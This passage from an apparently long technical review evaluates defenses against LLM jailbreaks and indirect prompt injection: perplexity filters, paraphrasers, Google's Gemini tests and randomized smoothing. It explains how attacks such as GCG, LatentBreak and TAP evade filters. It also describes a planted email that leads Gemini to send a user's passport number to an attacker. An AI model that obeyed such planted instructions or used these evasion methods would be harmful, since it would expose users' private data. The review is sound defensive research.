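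Perplexity alone was still a poor test, because some of the roughly 175,000 ordinary prompts in the comparison scored ten times higher than the attacks. Many of these were very short, whereas a GCG prompt is fairly long because it contains a full request and a suffix. Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained a small classifier on perplexity and length in tokens. Its F2 score, which penalizes missed attacks more than false alarms, was 94.2%, compared with 87.2% for a simple perplexity cutoff of 1,000.

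On the test set, the filter caught 355 of 359 machine-made attacks but none of the 23 human-written jailbreaks, which had perplexities similar to ordinary text. Alon and Kamfonas ran GCG with its default settings, and they expected a version that took perplexity into account to produce strings with lower perplexity. Length is an even weaker obstacle because an attacker can easily change it.

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested an attacker who takes perplexity into account. They set the filter's threshold at the highest perplexity of any request in AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. The filter therefore passes every AdvBench request that has no jailbreak string attached, and the model has to refuse it. Against ordinary GCG on five models, a windowed filter caught every attack, and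 a plain filter missed 1% of attacks on one model.

They then changed the goal of the search to

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ppl}},$$

where the first term is low when the model agrees to the request, the second is low when the suffix is predictable, and $\alpha$ sets the balance. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the suffixes almost always got past the plain filter, but only 20% got past the windowed one. A larger $\alpha$ made the attack useless: the model then complied less often than it did with the bare request.

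Shortening the suffix helped the attacker. At the same $\alpha$, 10-token suffixes jailbroke the models 52% of the time and passed a windowed filter 32% of the time, compared with 32% and 17% for 20-token suffixes. If the two outcomes were independent, about 17% of the shorter suffixes and 5% of the longer ones would both pass the filter and jailbreak the models. An attacker with a private copy of the system could repeat the search and submit only the suffixes that did both.

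### Why text seemed safer than images

Jain and colleagues suggested that filters might work better for text than they had for images, because searching over tokens is much harder. They estimated that GCG takes 100,000 to a million times as much computation as attacks on images. They therefore proposed limiting the attacker's computation instead of the size of the change to the input, and counted a defense as useful if it greatly increased the computation an attack needs.

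They also considered full white-box robustness an unrealistic standard for commercial chatbots. The company keeps the parameters and the filter secret, and anyone who obtained the parameters could fine-tune away the safety training without needing a jailbreak.

The image results support part of this contrast. Uesato and colleagues' attack on a PixelCNN filter had the same kind of combined goal and evaded the filter completely, but GCG could not do the same for text. Jain and colleagues left open whether GCG failed because text is inherently harder to attack or because the search methods of 2023 were weak.

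Their experiment could not show whether fluent jailbreaks are rare or the search had just failed to find them. The human-written jailbreaks in Alon and Kamfonas's data were already predictable and, according to the people who collected them, effective. It was still unclear whether a program could find such prompts with a reasonable amount of computation.

### Stronger searches

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, used an improved version of GCG against Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a perplexity filter in front of it. The attack succeeded on 99.3% of 50 AdvBench requests, averaged over three runs. The filter gave Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B no measurable protection either.

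Chen and colleagues attack the filter and the model together, searching for a suffix that passes the filter and gets the model to answer. In a shorter test limited to 100 search steps, this attack succeeded 88% of the time. The success rate fell to 8% when the search ignored the filter, and to 9.3% when the search and the final test split the same text into tokens differently. An evaluator who made either mistake would have concluded that the filter worked.

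Using gradients to choose tokens cut the attack's success rate from 88% to 42.7%, so the lack of smooth gradients in text was less of an obstacle than it had seemed. The shorter search tried at most 51,200 candidates per request, about a tenth of the 513,000 model evaluations that Jain and colleagues had allowed. However, each search started from the suffix found for an earlier request, and without that suffix the success rate was only 36%.

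The 99.3% figure probably overstates the harm, because Chen and colleagues look for refusal phrases in the reply, and a model can give a useless answer without refusing. They also acknowledge that real attackers usually know less about the system. But the test refutes the claim that a perplexity filter can withstand a white-box attacker.

### Rewording the request

LatentBreak, an attack by Mura and colleagues, replaces words in the harmful request with near-synonyms instead of adding a suffix. It keeps a replacement if it brings the model's internal state closer to the state that harmless requests produce. A second language model checks that the request still means the same thing. The rewritten requests are usually 6% to 33% longer than the original and read like normal sentences.

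The researchers tested it against their sliding filter, which used a window of 10 tokens and a threshold that rejected 0.5% of 600 harmless prompts. The table shows attack success on 159 harmful requests before and after filtering. The third column covers an attack that combines a suffix with a long fixed template.

| Model | Bare request | GCG suffix | Template and suffix | LatentBreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
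| Mistral-7B | 17.0% → 17.0% | 79.9% → 0% | 88.1% → 0% | 75.5% → 71.1% |
| Vicuna-13B | 34.0% → 34.0% | 89.9% → 0% | 84.9% → 3.1% | 74.8% → 66.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0% → 0% | 1.9% → 0% | 91.2% → 0% | 28.3% → 23.9% |
| Gpt-oss-20B | 0.6% → 0.6% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 10.7% → 9.4% |

The filter nearly eliminated the attacks that add a suffix but stopped few of LatentBreak's reworded requests. LatentBreak isn't designed to lower perplexity, so a version that was might get even more requests past the filter. But its high success on Mistral and Vicuna is partly due to weak safety training, since those models often complied with the unmodified request. On the better-defended Llama-3-8B and Gpt-oss-20B, most reworded requests failed with or without a filter.

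The filter also stopped many fluent prompts written by other language models. In two such attacks on Vicuna-13B, the success rate fell from 66% to 18.9% and from 70% to 14.5%. Mura and colleagues attribute the drop to brief spikes in perplexity within wordy prompts. These prompts were six to seven times as long as the original requests, so the filter may have caught some simply because they contained more windows.

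The filter's success also depended heavily on which model computed the perplexity. The results above used a version of Llama-3-8B trained to resist jailbreaks. When each protected model scored its own prompts, the filter stopped none of the GCG attacks on Gemma-7B and none of the template attacks on Qwen-7B. Without the filter, AutoDAN, an attack that evolves long readable templates, succeeded 94.3% of the time on Mistral-7B. The filter stopped all of these AutoDAN attacks when the Llama model computed the perplexity, but none when Mistral-7B scored its own prompts.

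This helps explain why *Less Diverse, Less Safe* (2025) found AutoDAN largely unaffected by filtering. The test used Qwen2.5-7B to calculate each attack prompt's perplexity and discarded the prompts with the highest values. Almost all of the discarded prompts came from GCG, and about 40% of the remaining AutoDAN prompts succeeded. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) objects that perplexity scores from different language models aren't comparable, and it calculates perplexity from short runs of tokens rather than using such a model.

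LatentBreak needs access to the model's internal states, and Mura and colleagues didn't test whether its prompts work on other models. An attacker without such access can use a black-box search instead. *Diffusion Language Models for Perplexity-Aware Black-Box Attacks* (2026) uses a diffusion language model to turn the points that such a search visits into readable prompts. A third of the successful attack prompts got through a filter that rejected 1% of 735 real user prompts. The same filter caught every prompt from a version of the search that produced random-looking text.

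### Looking for a change within the prompt

Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, tried to detect fluent suffixes without relying on high average perplexity. They collected 1,012 attack prompts from five methods and chose 1,012 honest prompts with perplexities matching those of the more fluent attacks, so that whole-prompt perplexity could not distinguish the two groups better than chance. The best windowed filters had F1 scores of 0.74 to 0.83, depending on the model. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and a perfect detector scores 1.

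Their detector tracks the model's uncertainty about the next token. It keeps a running total that grows while uncertainty stays above the level measured on the developer's own instructions, and it flags the prompt when the total gets too high. A single strange word adds little to the total, but a suffix that keeps the model uncertain for many tokens adds a lot. F1 rose to between 0.77 and 0.85. On Llama-2-7B, a running total of each token's negative log-likelihood scored 0.87, compared with 0.82 for uncertainty. The gain therefore comes mainly from adding up evidence along the prompt, and ordinary likelihood is still useful when totaled this way.

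The improvement is modest, and on Llama-2-7B one in five flagged prompts was not an attack, even though half of all the prompts were. Some of the attacks were designed to be fluent and some to evade a separate safety classifier, but none were designed to evade this detector. Alshaalan and Rodrigues warn that an attacker could search for suffixes that cause little change in uncertainty.

### Honest prompts that look strange

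Jain and colleagues also ran their filters on AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary instructions for chatbots. On average, the plain filter flagged 6% of them and the windowed filter flagged 9%. The windowed filter's rate ranged from 2.5% to 16%, depending on the scoring model. They concluded that dropping one in ten legitimate requests would be unacceptable for a service.

A higher perplexity threshold reduces false alarms, but most alarms can still be false because ordinary prompts vastly outnumber attacks. Suppose one prompt in a thousand is an attack, and a filter catches every attack but also flags 0.5% of ordinary prompts. In a million prompts, it flags 1,000 attacks and about 5,000 ordinary prompts, so about five out of six alarms are false.

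Some users would get far more of these false alarms than others. Alon and Kamfonas found high perplexity in honest prompts that contained code, formulas, misspelled English, unusual symbols or non-English text, especially when the prompts were short. GPT-2 couldn't compute a perplexity for some one-word replies, such as "yes" and "continue", which make sense only as part of a conversation.

*Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) shows that a single typo can raise perplexity more than reversing a sentence's meaning does. GPT-2 gives "This film is good" a perplexity of 137. Changing "good" to "bad" raises it to 237, while misspelling "good" as "goodd" raises it to 1,045. The misspelled sentence would fail the cutoff of 1,000 that worked best in Alon and Kamfonas's test of perplexity alone.

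A dialect or a less common language can get low probabilities even without mistakes, because the scoring model's training data contained little of it. An overall false-alarm rate can hide this. If 2% of users write in a language where the filter flags 20% of prompts, and it flags 0.1% of everyone else's, the overall rate is only about 0.5%. Mura and colleagues set their 0.5% rate using prompts from three instruction datasets, so it may not hold for people who write differently. Alshaalan and Rodrigues recommend checking false alarms separately for each language and subject. They took half of their honest prompts from a multilingual set of questions, and easily found some that looked as unusual as the attacks.

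Other measures of strangeness have similar problems. Zychlinski and Kainan (2025) found in *Broken-Token* that perplexity didn't clearly separate ordinary prompts from requests disguised with ciphers or other encodings. They measured the average number of characters per token instead, because a tokenizer breaks unfamiliar text into many small pieces. This identified encoded English with over 99% accuracy, but it worked much less well once the ordinary prompts included Chinese and Arabic. They had to add a second tokenizer to recognize those scripts, and they didn't study encoded text in such scripts.

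Honest users also have less freedom to get around a filter than attackers, who can try different wordings until one passes. A programmer who needs help with an error message, for example, has to paste in that message. Jain and colleagues suggest sending suspicious prompts to another defense instead of rejecting them, which would make a false alarm less harmful.

Alshaalan and Rodrigues tried a version of this in which a safety classifier, LLaMA Guard, checks only the prompts that their detector flags. This cut the number of checks by 34% to 42%, depending on the version of LLaMA Guard, without lowering the combined F1 score. But every attack in that test had a machine-made suffix. A persuasive jailbreak in ordinary language could pass the detector and never reach the classifier, which, unlike the detector, classifies prompts by meaning.

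## Rewriting untrusted text: Google's tests on Gemini

A paraphraser rewords a prompt before it reaches the protected model, whereas a perplexity filter can only accept or reject it. Language models generate text by choosing probable next tokens, so the paraphrase tends to be ordinary prose even when the input was not. Paraphrasing relies on this tendency to move the input toward the data distribution, much as Defense-GAN relied on a generator that could produce only clean-looking digits. The paraphraser doesn't measure likelihood or search for a likelier text.

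### What a paraphraser removes

Jain and colleagues modeled their paraphrase defense on image purifiers of this kind. They expected a paraphraser to change a string of odd tokens enough that it would stop working. To test this, they had ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) paraphrase harmful requests that ended in GCG suffixes, then gave the results to three small open models. The table shows how often each model complied.

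| Model | Bare request | With suffix | With suffix, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 5% | 79% | 5% |
| Guanaco-7B | 31% | 96% | 33% |
| Alpaca-7B | 95% | 96% | 88% |

On Vicuna and Guanaco, paraphrasing brought compliance back to about the rate for the same request without the attack. This didn't help on Alpaca, which complies with almost any harmful request. The defense therefore works only if the protected model refuses the request when there is no attack. Paraphrasing did lower Alpaca's rate slightly, because ChatGPT sometimes refused to paraphrase and Alpaca received an apology instead of the request. A paraphraser with safety training thus also filters requests, and some of the protection in such tests may come from its refusals.

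Paraphrasing also lowered the models' scores on everyday instructions, by about 10% for Vicuna and Alpaca and 15% for Guanaco. ChatGPT occasionally answered an instruction instead of rewording it, and Vicuna then thanked the user for the information. The 100-token limit on paraphrases may also have cut off some longer instructions.

Jain and colleagues also showed that an attacker can steer a paraphraser. The attacker first finds a gibberish string that jailbreaks the protected model, then searches for an input that makes the paraphraser write that string. They used LLaMA-2-7B-chat as the paraphraser and, with access to its parameters, found an input that made it reproduce a ten-token gibberish string exactly. They expected this to be much harder when the paraphraser's parameters are secret. A fluent jailbreak doesn't need this search, because its meaning can survive paraphrasing.

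### Backtranslation and purifier agents

*Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation* (2024) reconstructs the prompt from the model's answer. The protected model drafts a response, and a language model guesses what request would have produced it. If the protected model refuses the guessed request, the system refuses the original prompt too. In one example, an elaborate role-play about planning a heist became a five-word request to steal from a high-value target. The attacker's wording can influence the guess only through the draft answer, so the guess loses much of the persuasive framing. Like paraphrasing, the method relies on the protected model to refuse a plainly worded request.

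In *Large Language Model Sentinel*, Lin and Zhao (2024) use a language model as a purifier agent, instructing it to correct spelling and remove redundant symbols while keeping the meaning and changing as few characters as possible. When GPT-3.5 had to classify sentences as positive or negative, the purifier cut the success rate of attacks from 56% to 24%. Lin and Zhao also had an attacking agent and the purifier take turns altering the same sentences. Neither won outright, although the attacker could change at most two letters at a time.

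These tests resemble the image setting more than the jailbreak setting, because each sentence has a correct label and usually a clean original. The purifier is also told what the classification task is and instructed to write a sentence that will get the correct label. It has to work out the label itself to do this, so part of the improvement may come from a second model solving the task.

More recent rewriters try to remove prompt injections from the emails, web pages and files that an assistant reads, and leave the user's request unchanged. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for these attacks, includes a paraphraser that must restate text as neutral, factual information. The "firewall" in *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) also receives the user's request and removes planted instructions unrelated to it. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) has a model extract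 only the data the assistant needs and checks the data's format. A second module cleans longer passages when the assistant needs the full text, but this module made more errors when the model reasoned for longer.

A rewriter given the user's request can remove an ordinary sentence because it is irrelevant to that request, which a likelihood test can't do. But the attacker can also address instructions to the rewriter.

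### An email with planted instructions

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin et al., 2025) describes how Google DeepMind tested paraphrasing and other defenses on its own models. In the main example, Gemini can read and send emails for a user, and the conversation so far contains the user's passport number. The user asks for a summary of the latest email. An attacker wrote that email and included an instruction for Gemini to send the passport number to the attacker's address.

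The attack succeeds only if Gemini calls the function for sending email with the right address and the right number. The attacker knows neither the number nor the earlier conversation, so the same message has to work on many users. Shi and colleagues tried each message on 500 invented conversations and reported the success rate of the best message, so a rate of 95% means that one message worked in 95% of the conversations.

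Three automated attacks wrote the messages:

- Actor Critic uses one model to draft messages and another to suggest improvements, guided by the probability that Gemini will obey. The messages are fluent.
- Beam Search starts with a plain instruction and adds random tokens, keeping those that raise the same probability. The messages end in gibberish, like GCG prompts.
- Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) has a model rewrite the message repeatedly and keeps the versions that bring Gemini's reply closest to the desired function call. It needs only Gemini's replies, and its messages are fluent.

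### Unadapted attacks on Gemini 1.5

Shi and colleagues first ran the attacks against Gemini 1.5 Flash with no defense, then tested whether the resulting messages still worked against the model with a defense added. The last column of the table shows the share of messages that a perplexity filter caught at a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless emails.

| Attack | Type of text | Success, no defense | Success, paraphrased | Caught by perplexity filter |
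|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor Critic | Fluent | 97.6% | 1% | 0% |
| Beam Search | Gibberish ending | 84.4% | 0% | 75% |
| TAP | Fluent | 82.4% | 40% | 0% |

The theory of purification predicts the Beam Search result, since the gibberish was improbable and the paraphraser did not preserve it. The Actor Critic result is more surprising. The perplexity filter caught none of these messages, so they were not especially improbable, yet paraphrasing stopped nearly all of them. Rewriting can evidently disrupt an attack that already looks like ordinary text.

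One likely reason is that the attack's exact wording was tuned to Gemini, and many injections stop working after small changes in phrasing. The paraphraser may also have refused to restate some messages, which Shi and colleagues describe as an extra layer of filtering. They don't report how often this happened, so readers can't tell how much of the effect came from rewording and how much from refusals.

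Results were similar on the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, where paraphrasing left success rates of 0% for Actor Critic, 0.8% for Beam Search and 36.4% for TAP. On both models, TAP's messages still worked after rewording much more often than those of the other two attacks, even though TAP had not yet adapted to the paraphraser.

Paraphrasing did not make Gemini's summaries worse. Shi and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Flash summarize 1,000 spam emails in response to ten different requests, and the average quality score was 0.305 with paraphrasing and 0.287 without. Jain and colleagues did measure losses, but they paraphrased the user's instructions, while Google paraphrased only the email. A summary also leaves out most details, so it may not show which ones paraphrasing lost. Shi and colleagues warn that paraphrasing could do more damage to complicated or detailed text, which their data may not include.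 An email with a booking code or a list of payments would be a better test.

Paraphrasing also adds a delay, because Gemini can't start processing the email until the paraphraser has finished. A filter can run while Gemini is writing its answer, and the system can discard the answer if the filter finds a problem.

### Adapted attacks on Gemini 2.0

Shi and colleagues next tested a different model, Gemini 2.0, on a different task. The model summarized a calendar invitation, and the attacker tried to make it write the user's passport number into the event description, where the attacker could read it. They first reused messages that the attacks had found against the undefended model. They then ran the attacks again with the paraphraser in place, so that each attack could adapt to it.

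| Attack | No defense | Paraphrased, unadapted attack | Paraphrased, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor Critic | 96.8% | 53.0% | 31.2% |
| Beam Search | 98.6% | 17.6% | 4.8% |
| TAP | 100% | 77.4% | 95.2% |

Actor Critic's success rate rose from 1% on Gemini 1.5 Flash to 31.2% on Gemini 2.0 because of the new model, the new task or both, not because the attack was adapted. The unadapted attack already succeeded 53% of the time on Gemini 2.0. Shi and colleagues found that results on Gemini 1.5 often didn't hold for Gemini 2.0, and they recommend testing defenses again on every new version.

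Adapting to the paraphraser helped only TAP. But knowing about a defense never leaves an attacker worse off, because they can always attack as if it weren't there. A fairer estimate of the risk therefore takes the higher result for each attack, with or without adaptation: 53.0% for Actor Critic, 17.6% for Beam Search and 95.2% for TAP, which an attacker able to use any of the three would choose.

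Shi and colleagues suspect that adapted attacks sometimes do worse because the defense makes their feedback noisy, much as obfuscated gradients mislead attacks on image classifiers. This would explain the Beam Search result. Beam Search adds random tokens and checks whether they help, but a paraphraser may discard those tokens or reword the rest of the message differently each time. TAP rewrites whole messages, so it can look for an instruction that still works when reworded. It found its best message with 1,080 queries to Gemini. Against Gemini 2.0 Flash without a defense, creating a highly successful message cost less than $10.

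Paraphrasing thus kept most of its effectiveness against messages with gibberish endings but almost none against the best fluent attack. Google's tests gave the paraphraser a simple instruction to restate the text and no information about what the user wanted. A rewriter told to remove instructions might have stopped more of TAP's messages, although TAP could have adapted to it too. The tests also left out the other safeguards in Google's products, so the figures cover only the model and the tested defense.

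A check that isn't given the attacker's text did much better. It receives the user's request and Gemini's proposed action, and is used to judge whether the action makes sense. If the user asked for a summary, editing the calendar event is suspicious even if the invitation looks ordinary. Adapted attacks got past this check in 0% of conversations with Actor Critic, 0.4% with Beam Search and 3% with TAP. The check would be less useful if the attacker's goal resembled the user's, for example when the user asked Gemini to forward some emails and the attacker only changed the recipient.

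Google's training of Gemini to ignore planted instructions also worked better against gibberish than against fluent attacks. Gemini 2.5 was trained on examples of successful attacks. With no other defense in place, the success rate of Beam Search, which produces gibberish, fell from 98.6% to 0% in the calendar test. TAP, which writes fluent attacks, still succeeded 94.6% of the time. Shi and colleagues think Gemini 2.5's greater general ability may have made it more responsive to fluent attacks, offsetting some of the benefit of the training.

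### The perplexity filter and its false alarms

On Gemini 1.5, the perplexity filter caught most Beam Search messages and no fluent ones. On Gemini 2.0, it barely helped even against Beam Search. The best unadapted Beam Search message succeeded 97.8% of the time with the filter, compared with 98.6% without a defense. Unadapted attacks succeeded 65.4% of the time for Actor Critic and 99.8% for TAP. When Shi and colleagues ran the attacks directly against the filter, Actor Critic succeeded 75.0% of the time, Beam Search 68.0% and TAP 62.4%.

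A filter can catch 75% of gibberish messages and still let an attack succeed nearly every time, because the detection rate covers all the messages the attack produced, while the success rate covers only the best one. If a quarter of the messages get through, the attacker can send one of those to everyone. The detection rates are also imprecise. The filter caught 68.75% of Beam Search messages on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is 11 out of 16, so the sample may have been very small. Checking 20 tokens at a time raised detection to 90.5% at the same false-alarm rate, but an attacker would still need only one message that passed.

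Because attacks are rare, even a 1% false-alarm rate would make most of the filter's alarms false. If one email in 1,000 contains an attack and the filter catches 75% of attacks, the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.75}{0.001 \times 0.75 + 0.999 \times 0.01} \approx 0.07.$$

In a million emails containing 1,000 attacks, the filter would catch 750 attacks and flag 9,990 legitimate emails, so about 7% of the emails it flagged would be attacks. That share assumes that every attack contains gibberish. If Actor Critic, Beam Search and TAP each produced a third of the attacks, the filter would catch about 250 of them, and about 2.4% of flagged emails would be attacks. A person who receives 100 emails a day would lose about one legitimate email a day to the filter.

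Like Alon and Kamfonas, Shi and colleagues expect code and mathematics to cause more false alarms, and they doubt that one threshold suits every subject.

A system that paraphrases every email avoids false alarms because it doesn't have to decide which ones are attacks. But it also delays every legitimate email and may drop details from it. Paraphrasing only flagged emails, as Jain and colleagues suggest for prompts, affects fewer legitimate emails but lets through every fluent attack that the filter misses.

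### Defenses tested on attackers who don't adapt

*AlcaTRAz* (Reš, Kaška and colleagues, 2026) defends models by making prompts look less ordinary. Its program inserts punctuation marks at set points in the prompt, such as before or after a particular word. To find a good rule for placing them, the program generated many candidates and repeatedly combined and altered those that most reduced harmful answers. The same rule protected 33 open-weight models against 22 types of jailbreak.

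A judge model scored each answer from 0, for no help with the harmful request, to 10, for full compliance. The inserted punctuation lowered the average score from 6.65 to 4.48 and the share of answers scoring 8 to 10 from 49.8% to 26.9%. The average usefulness score for answers to short, harmless questions fell only slightly, from 8.62 to 8.35. The program had used the same judge to choose its rule, so the scores may partly reflect that judge's biases.

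AlcaTRAz makes it harder to conclude that paraphrasing works because it moves text toward ordinary language. Changing a jailbreak in almost any direction can break it, at least for many jailbreaks. Similarly, image purifiers often protect a classifier even while moving the picture further from the clean original.

Moving a prompt away from ordinary text can make a model more likely to comply with harmful requests, because safety training may not cover the altered version. Jain and colleagues found signs of this when they randomly split words into smaller tokens than usual. On Vicuna, this lowered the success of GCG suffixes from 79% to 52%, but raised compliance with harmful requests that had no suffix from 6% to 11%. Reš and colleagues also saw rare cases in which a model refused the original prompt but answered the one with added punctuation.

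Reš and colleagues explicitly claim no robustness against an attacker who knows the rule. The rule involves no randomness, so such an attacker could apply it to each draft and see exactly what the protected model would receive. Even without this knowledge, an attack that builds its suffix by random search had a median score of 8 after the defense.

Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, compared 15 defenses using attacks selected for their success on undefended models. A perplexity filter reduced attack success by only 19.2% on average and lowered the quality of ordinary answers by 8.9%. They acknowledge that their selection may miss attacks aimed at a specific defense, so the true reduction could be even smaller. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of defenses that work on the prompt, also assumes an attacker who doesn't know which defense is in place.

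Low attack success rates in tests of this kind have often been misleading. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to 12 published defenses, none of them a paraphraser, and bypassed most of them more than 90% of the time. The original papers for most of these defenses had reported attack success rates near zero.

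## Random masking, denoising and what can be proved for text

AlcaTRAz always inserts punctuation by the same rule, so an attacker can predict the result. Smoothing instead alters several copies of the prompt at random and takes a vote among them. In some versions, a language model repairs the copies before the vote, and some come with a certificate.

### Random characters and a vote

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, noticed that the gibberish suffixes produced by GCG are fragile. Changing a tenth of a suffix's characters could cut its success rate to below 1%. A defender doesn't know where a suffix starts, or whether there is one, so SmoothLLM alters the whole prompt:

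1. Make up to about 20 copies of the prompt. In each copy, insert random characters, replace some characters at random, or overwrite one continuous stretch.
2. Run the model on every copy, and have a judge program decide whether each response complies with a harmful request.
3. Return one of the responses that agree with the majority.

Without a defense, GCG succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna and about half the time on Llama-2. With random character replacement and more than six copies of the prompt, its success rate fell below 1% on both. The defense was less effective against PAIR, which uses a language model to keep rewriting a request in fluent prose. PAIR's success rate fell by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5 but only halved on Vicuna and GPT-4. A fluent jailbreak, like any fluent sentence, usually keeps its meaning despite a few typos.

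The typos also make harmless prompts harder to answer. When SmoothLLM altered 5% of characters, Llama-2's accuracy on questions about everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. Robey and colleagues propose answering the original prompt unless every altered copy produces a harmful response, and they report that this restores normal performance without weakening the defense. But under that rule, the model would answer an attacker's unaltered prompt if even one copy produced a harmless response, so it is unclear how this would protect the model.

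SmoothLLM's certificate assumes that an attack fails whenever at least $k$ characters of its suffix change, and works otherwise. Robey and colleagues can then calculate the probability $\alpha$ that one altered copy defuses the attack. The chance that a vote among $N$ copies stops it is

$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom{N}{t}\alpha^{t}(1-\alpha)^{N-t}.$$

If $\alpha$ is 0.8, ten copies stop the attack 99.4% of the time. But this relies on an assumption about the attack, which the defender doesn't control. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that the assumption rarely holds in practice, because attack success rates decline exponentially as more characters change instead of dropping to zero at some $k$. The paper replaces it with a weaker assumption based on measurements of GCG and PAIR, but a sturdier attack could still violate it. According to *Breaking the Assumptions*, this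 kind of guarantee doesn't apply to attacks that don't rely on a compact suffix, such as semantic jailbreaks.

### Masking words and restoring them

*Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2024) describes a defense that masks random words in copies of the input and has the protected model fill in the gaps. The model then answers each restored copy, and the system takes a vote. If more than 60% of the words are masked, the system deletes the masks instead, because guessing so many missing words could change the meaning. An earlier paper on the method, *Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising* (2023), explains that language models handle masked text poorly because they aren't trained for it.

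Ji and colleagues tested the method on Vicuna-13B. The table shows the share of harmful prompts the model refused when each defense altered 30% of the text. The first two rows reuse prompts that had already jailbroken the undefended model. In the third row, the PAIR attack could adjust its prompts to the defense.

| Attack | No defense | SmoothLLM | Masking only | Masking and restoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
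| GCG, reused | 0% | 24% | 86% | 100% |
| PAIR, reused | 0% | 54% | 78% | 86% |
| PAIR, adapted | 28% | 50% | 66% | 68% |

SmoothLLM worked much better against GCG with less noise. When it altered 5% of the text, the model refused 86% of the prompts. With more noise, the model often replied that it couldn't understand the question, which Ji and colleagues don't count as a refusal. Restoring the words helped against reused prompts, but it raised the refusal rate by only two points when PAIR could adapt to the defense, and the model still failed to refuse about a third of the requests.

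*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) presents a newer defense that also repairs altered prompts. The paper reports that the defense works against adaptive attacks, although the defense's designers ran those tests themselves.

### Purifiers for text classifiers

*Text Adversarial Purification as Defense against Adversarial Attacks* (2022) adapts image purification to text classifiers, which attackers usually fool by misspelling words or replacing them with synonyms. The method masks words and refills them with a masked language model, which is trained to guess missing words. One round gave poor protection, so the method repeats the process on several copies of the text.

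Gietz and Kalita (2024), in *MaskPure*, use a similar design. They mask 30% of the words, refill them with a model trained on the same kind of text, and combine the classifier's results for 11 copies. They tested it on AG News, a collection of news stories sorted by topic, using TextFooler, an attack that substitutes synonyms. The undefended classifier was 16.5% accurate under attack. MaskPure's accuracy depended heavily on what the system revealed about the vote:

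| Output of the vote | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Average of the classifier's probabilities | 53.5% |
| Share of votes for each topic | 69.3% |
| Winning topic only | 84.0% |

The purifier is the same in all three rows. TextFooler finds vulnerable words by removing each word in turn and measuring the change in the classifier's confidence. If the system reveals only the winning topic, most removals appear to change nothing. About 30 points of the measured robustness therefore come from giving the attacker less information. Gietz and Kalita acknowledge that voting misleads this kind of search and that researchers need attacks that work despite it. The certificate they calculate for MaskPure is much weaker, typically covering changes to only one or two words.

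*DiffuseDef* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) applies diffusion to a classifier's internal representation of a text. This representation consists of continuous numbers, so DiffuseDef can add Gaussian noise to it as DiffPure does to pixels. It makes ten noisy copies, denoises each in five steps and averages the results. On AG News, DiffuseDef kept 84.5% to 86.0% accuracy under three black-box attacks, compared with 10% to 27% for an undefended classifier. Two attacks with access to the model's parameters and gradients lowered its accuracy to 59.4% and 68.1%. On IMDB film reviews, the same two attacks lowered it to 50.3% and 28.2%.

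Denoising brought the representations of clean and attacked texts only about 15% closer together, yet accuracy under TextFooler rose from 54.7% to 84.5%. Li and colleagues suggest that random noise and averaging make vulnerable words harder to find, which may partly explain the gain.

Alotaibi and Ahmed wrote in June 2026 that no published adaptive attack had broken DiffuseDef or MaskPure, but that nobody had tested either with an attack that computes gradients through the purifier, as researchers had done with DiffPure. *Breaking the Assumptions*, an audit from August 2026, covers six other defenses and neither of these. The lack of a successful attack mostly reflects a lack of attempts, and DiffuseDef's 28.2% on film reviews is already a poor result. Both purifiers protect classifiers, and neither paper tests jailbreaks.

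### Why high scores are weak evidence

Chen and colleagues tested three randomized defenses against the white-box attack that had defeated perplexity filters. The first masks randomly chosen tokens, the second replaces them with random ones, and both then use a text diffusion model to purify the result. The third is SmoothLLM. The attacker could add a 20-token suffix to each harmful request. The table shows how often each model still refused.

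| Model | Random masking | Random replacement | SmoothLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 86% | 82% | 62% |
| Llama-2-7B | 88% | 86% | 68% |
| Llama-3-8B | 80% | 82% | 64% |

Nearly all the defenses without randomness fell to 0% in the same test. Chen and colleagues nevertheless regard the high scores as misleading. A twenty-token suffix can change what a request means, for example by telling the model to refuse and explain why the request is dangerous. A detector that classifies the whole prompt should then change its label from harmful to safe, so it can't be robust to every suffix of that length. An attack that leaves robustness above 60% is probably missing many suffixes that would work.

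This argument applies better to a detector than to the refusals in the table, because a model that obeyed the example suffix would refuse and count as robust. But attacks on SmoothLLM support the same conclusion. Robey and colleagues tried an adaptive attack, computed on a smooth approximation of their defense, and it did no better than ordinary GCG. Chen and colleagues later attacked the defense itself and succeeded on 32% to 38% of requests. Some of those successes may be harmless, since a response complaining that the prompt makes no sense also counts as a success.

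The random changes seem to have helped the attacker in one case. Chen and colleagues also tested attacks prepared without knowledge of the defense, including one that fills the prompt with examples of a model complying with harmful requests. Vicuna refused 66% of that attack's prompts with no defense, 30% with random masking and 16% with random replacement.

### A proof for random masking

A certificate doesn't depend on how good the available attacks are. For random masking, the proof takes only a few steps.

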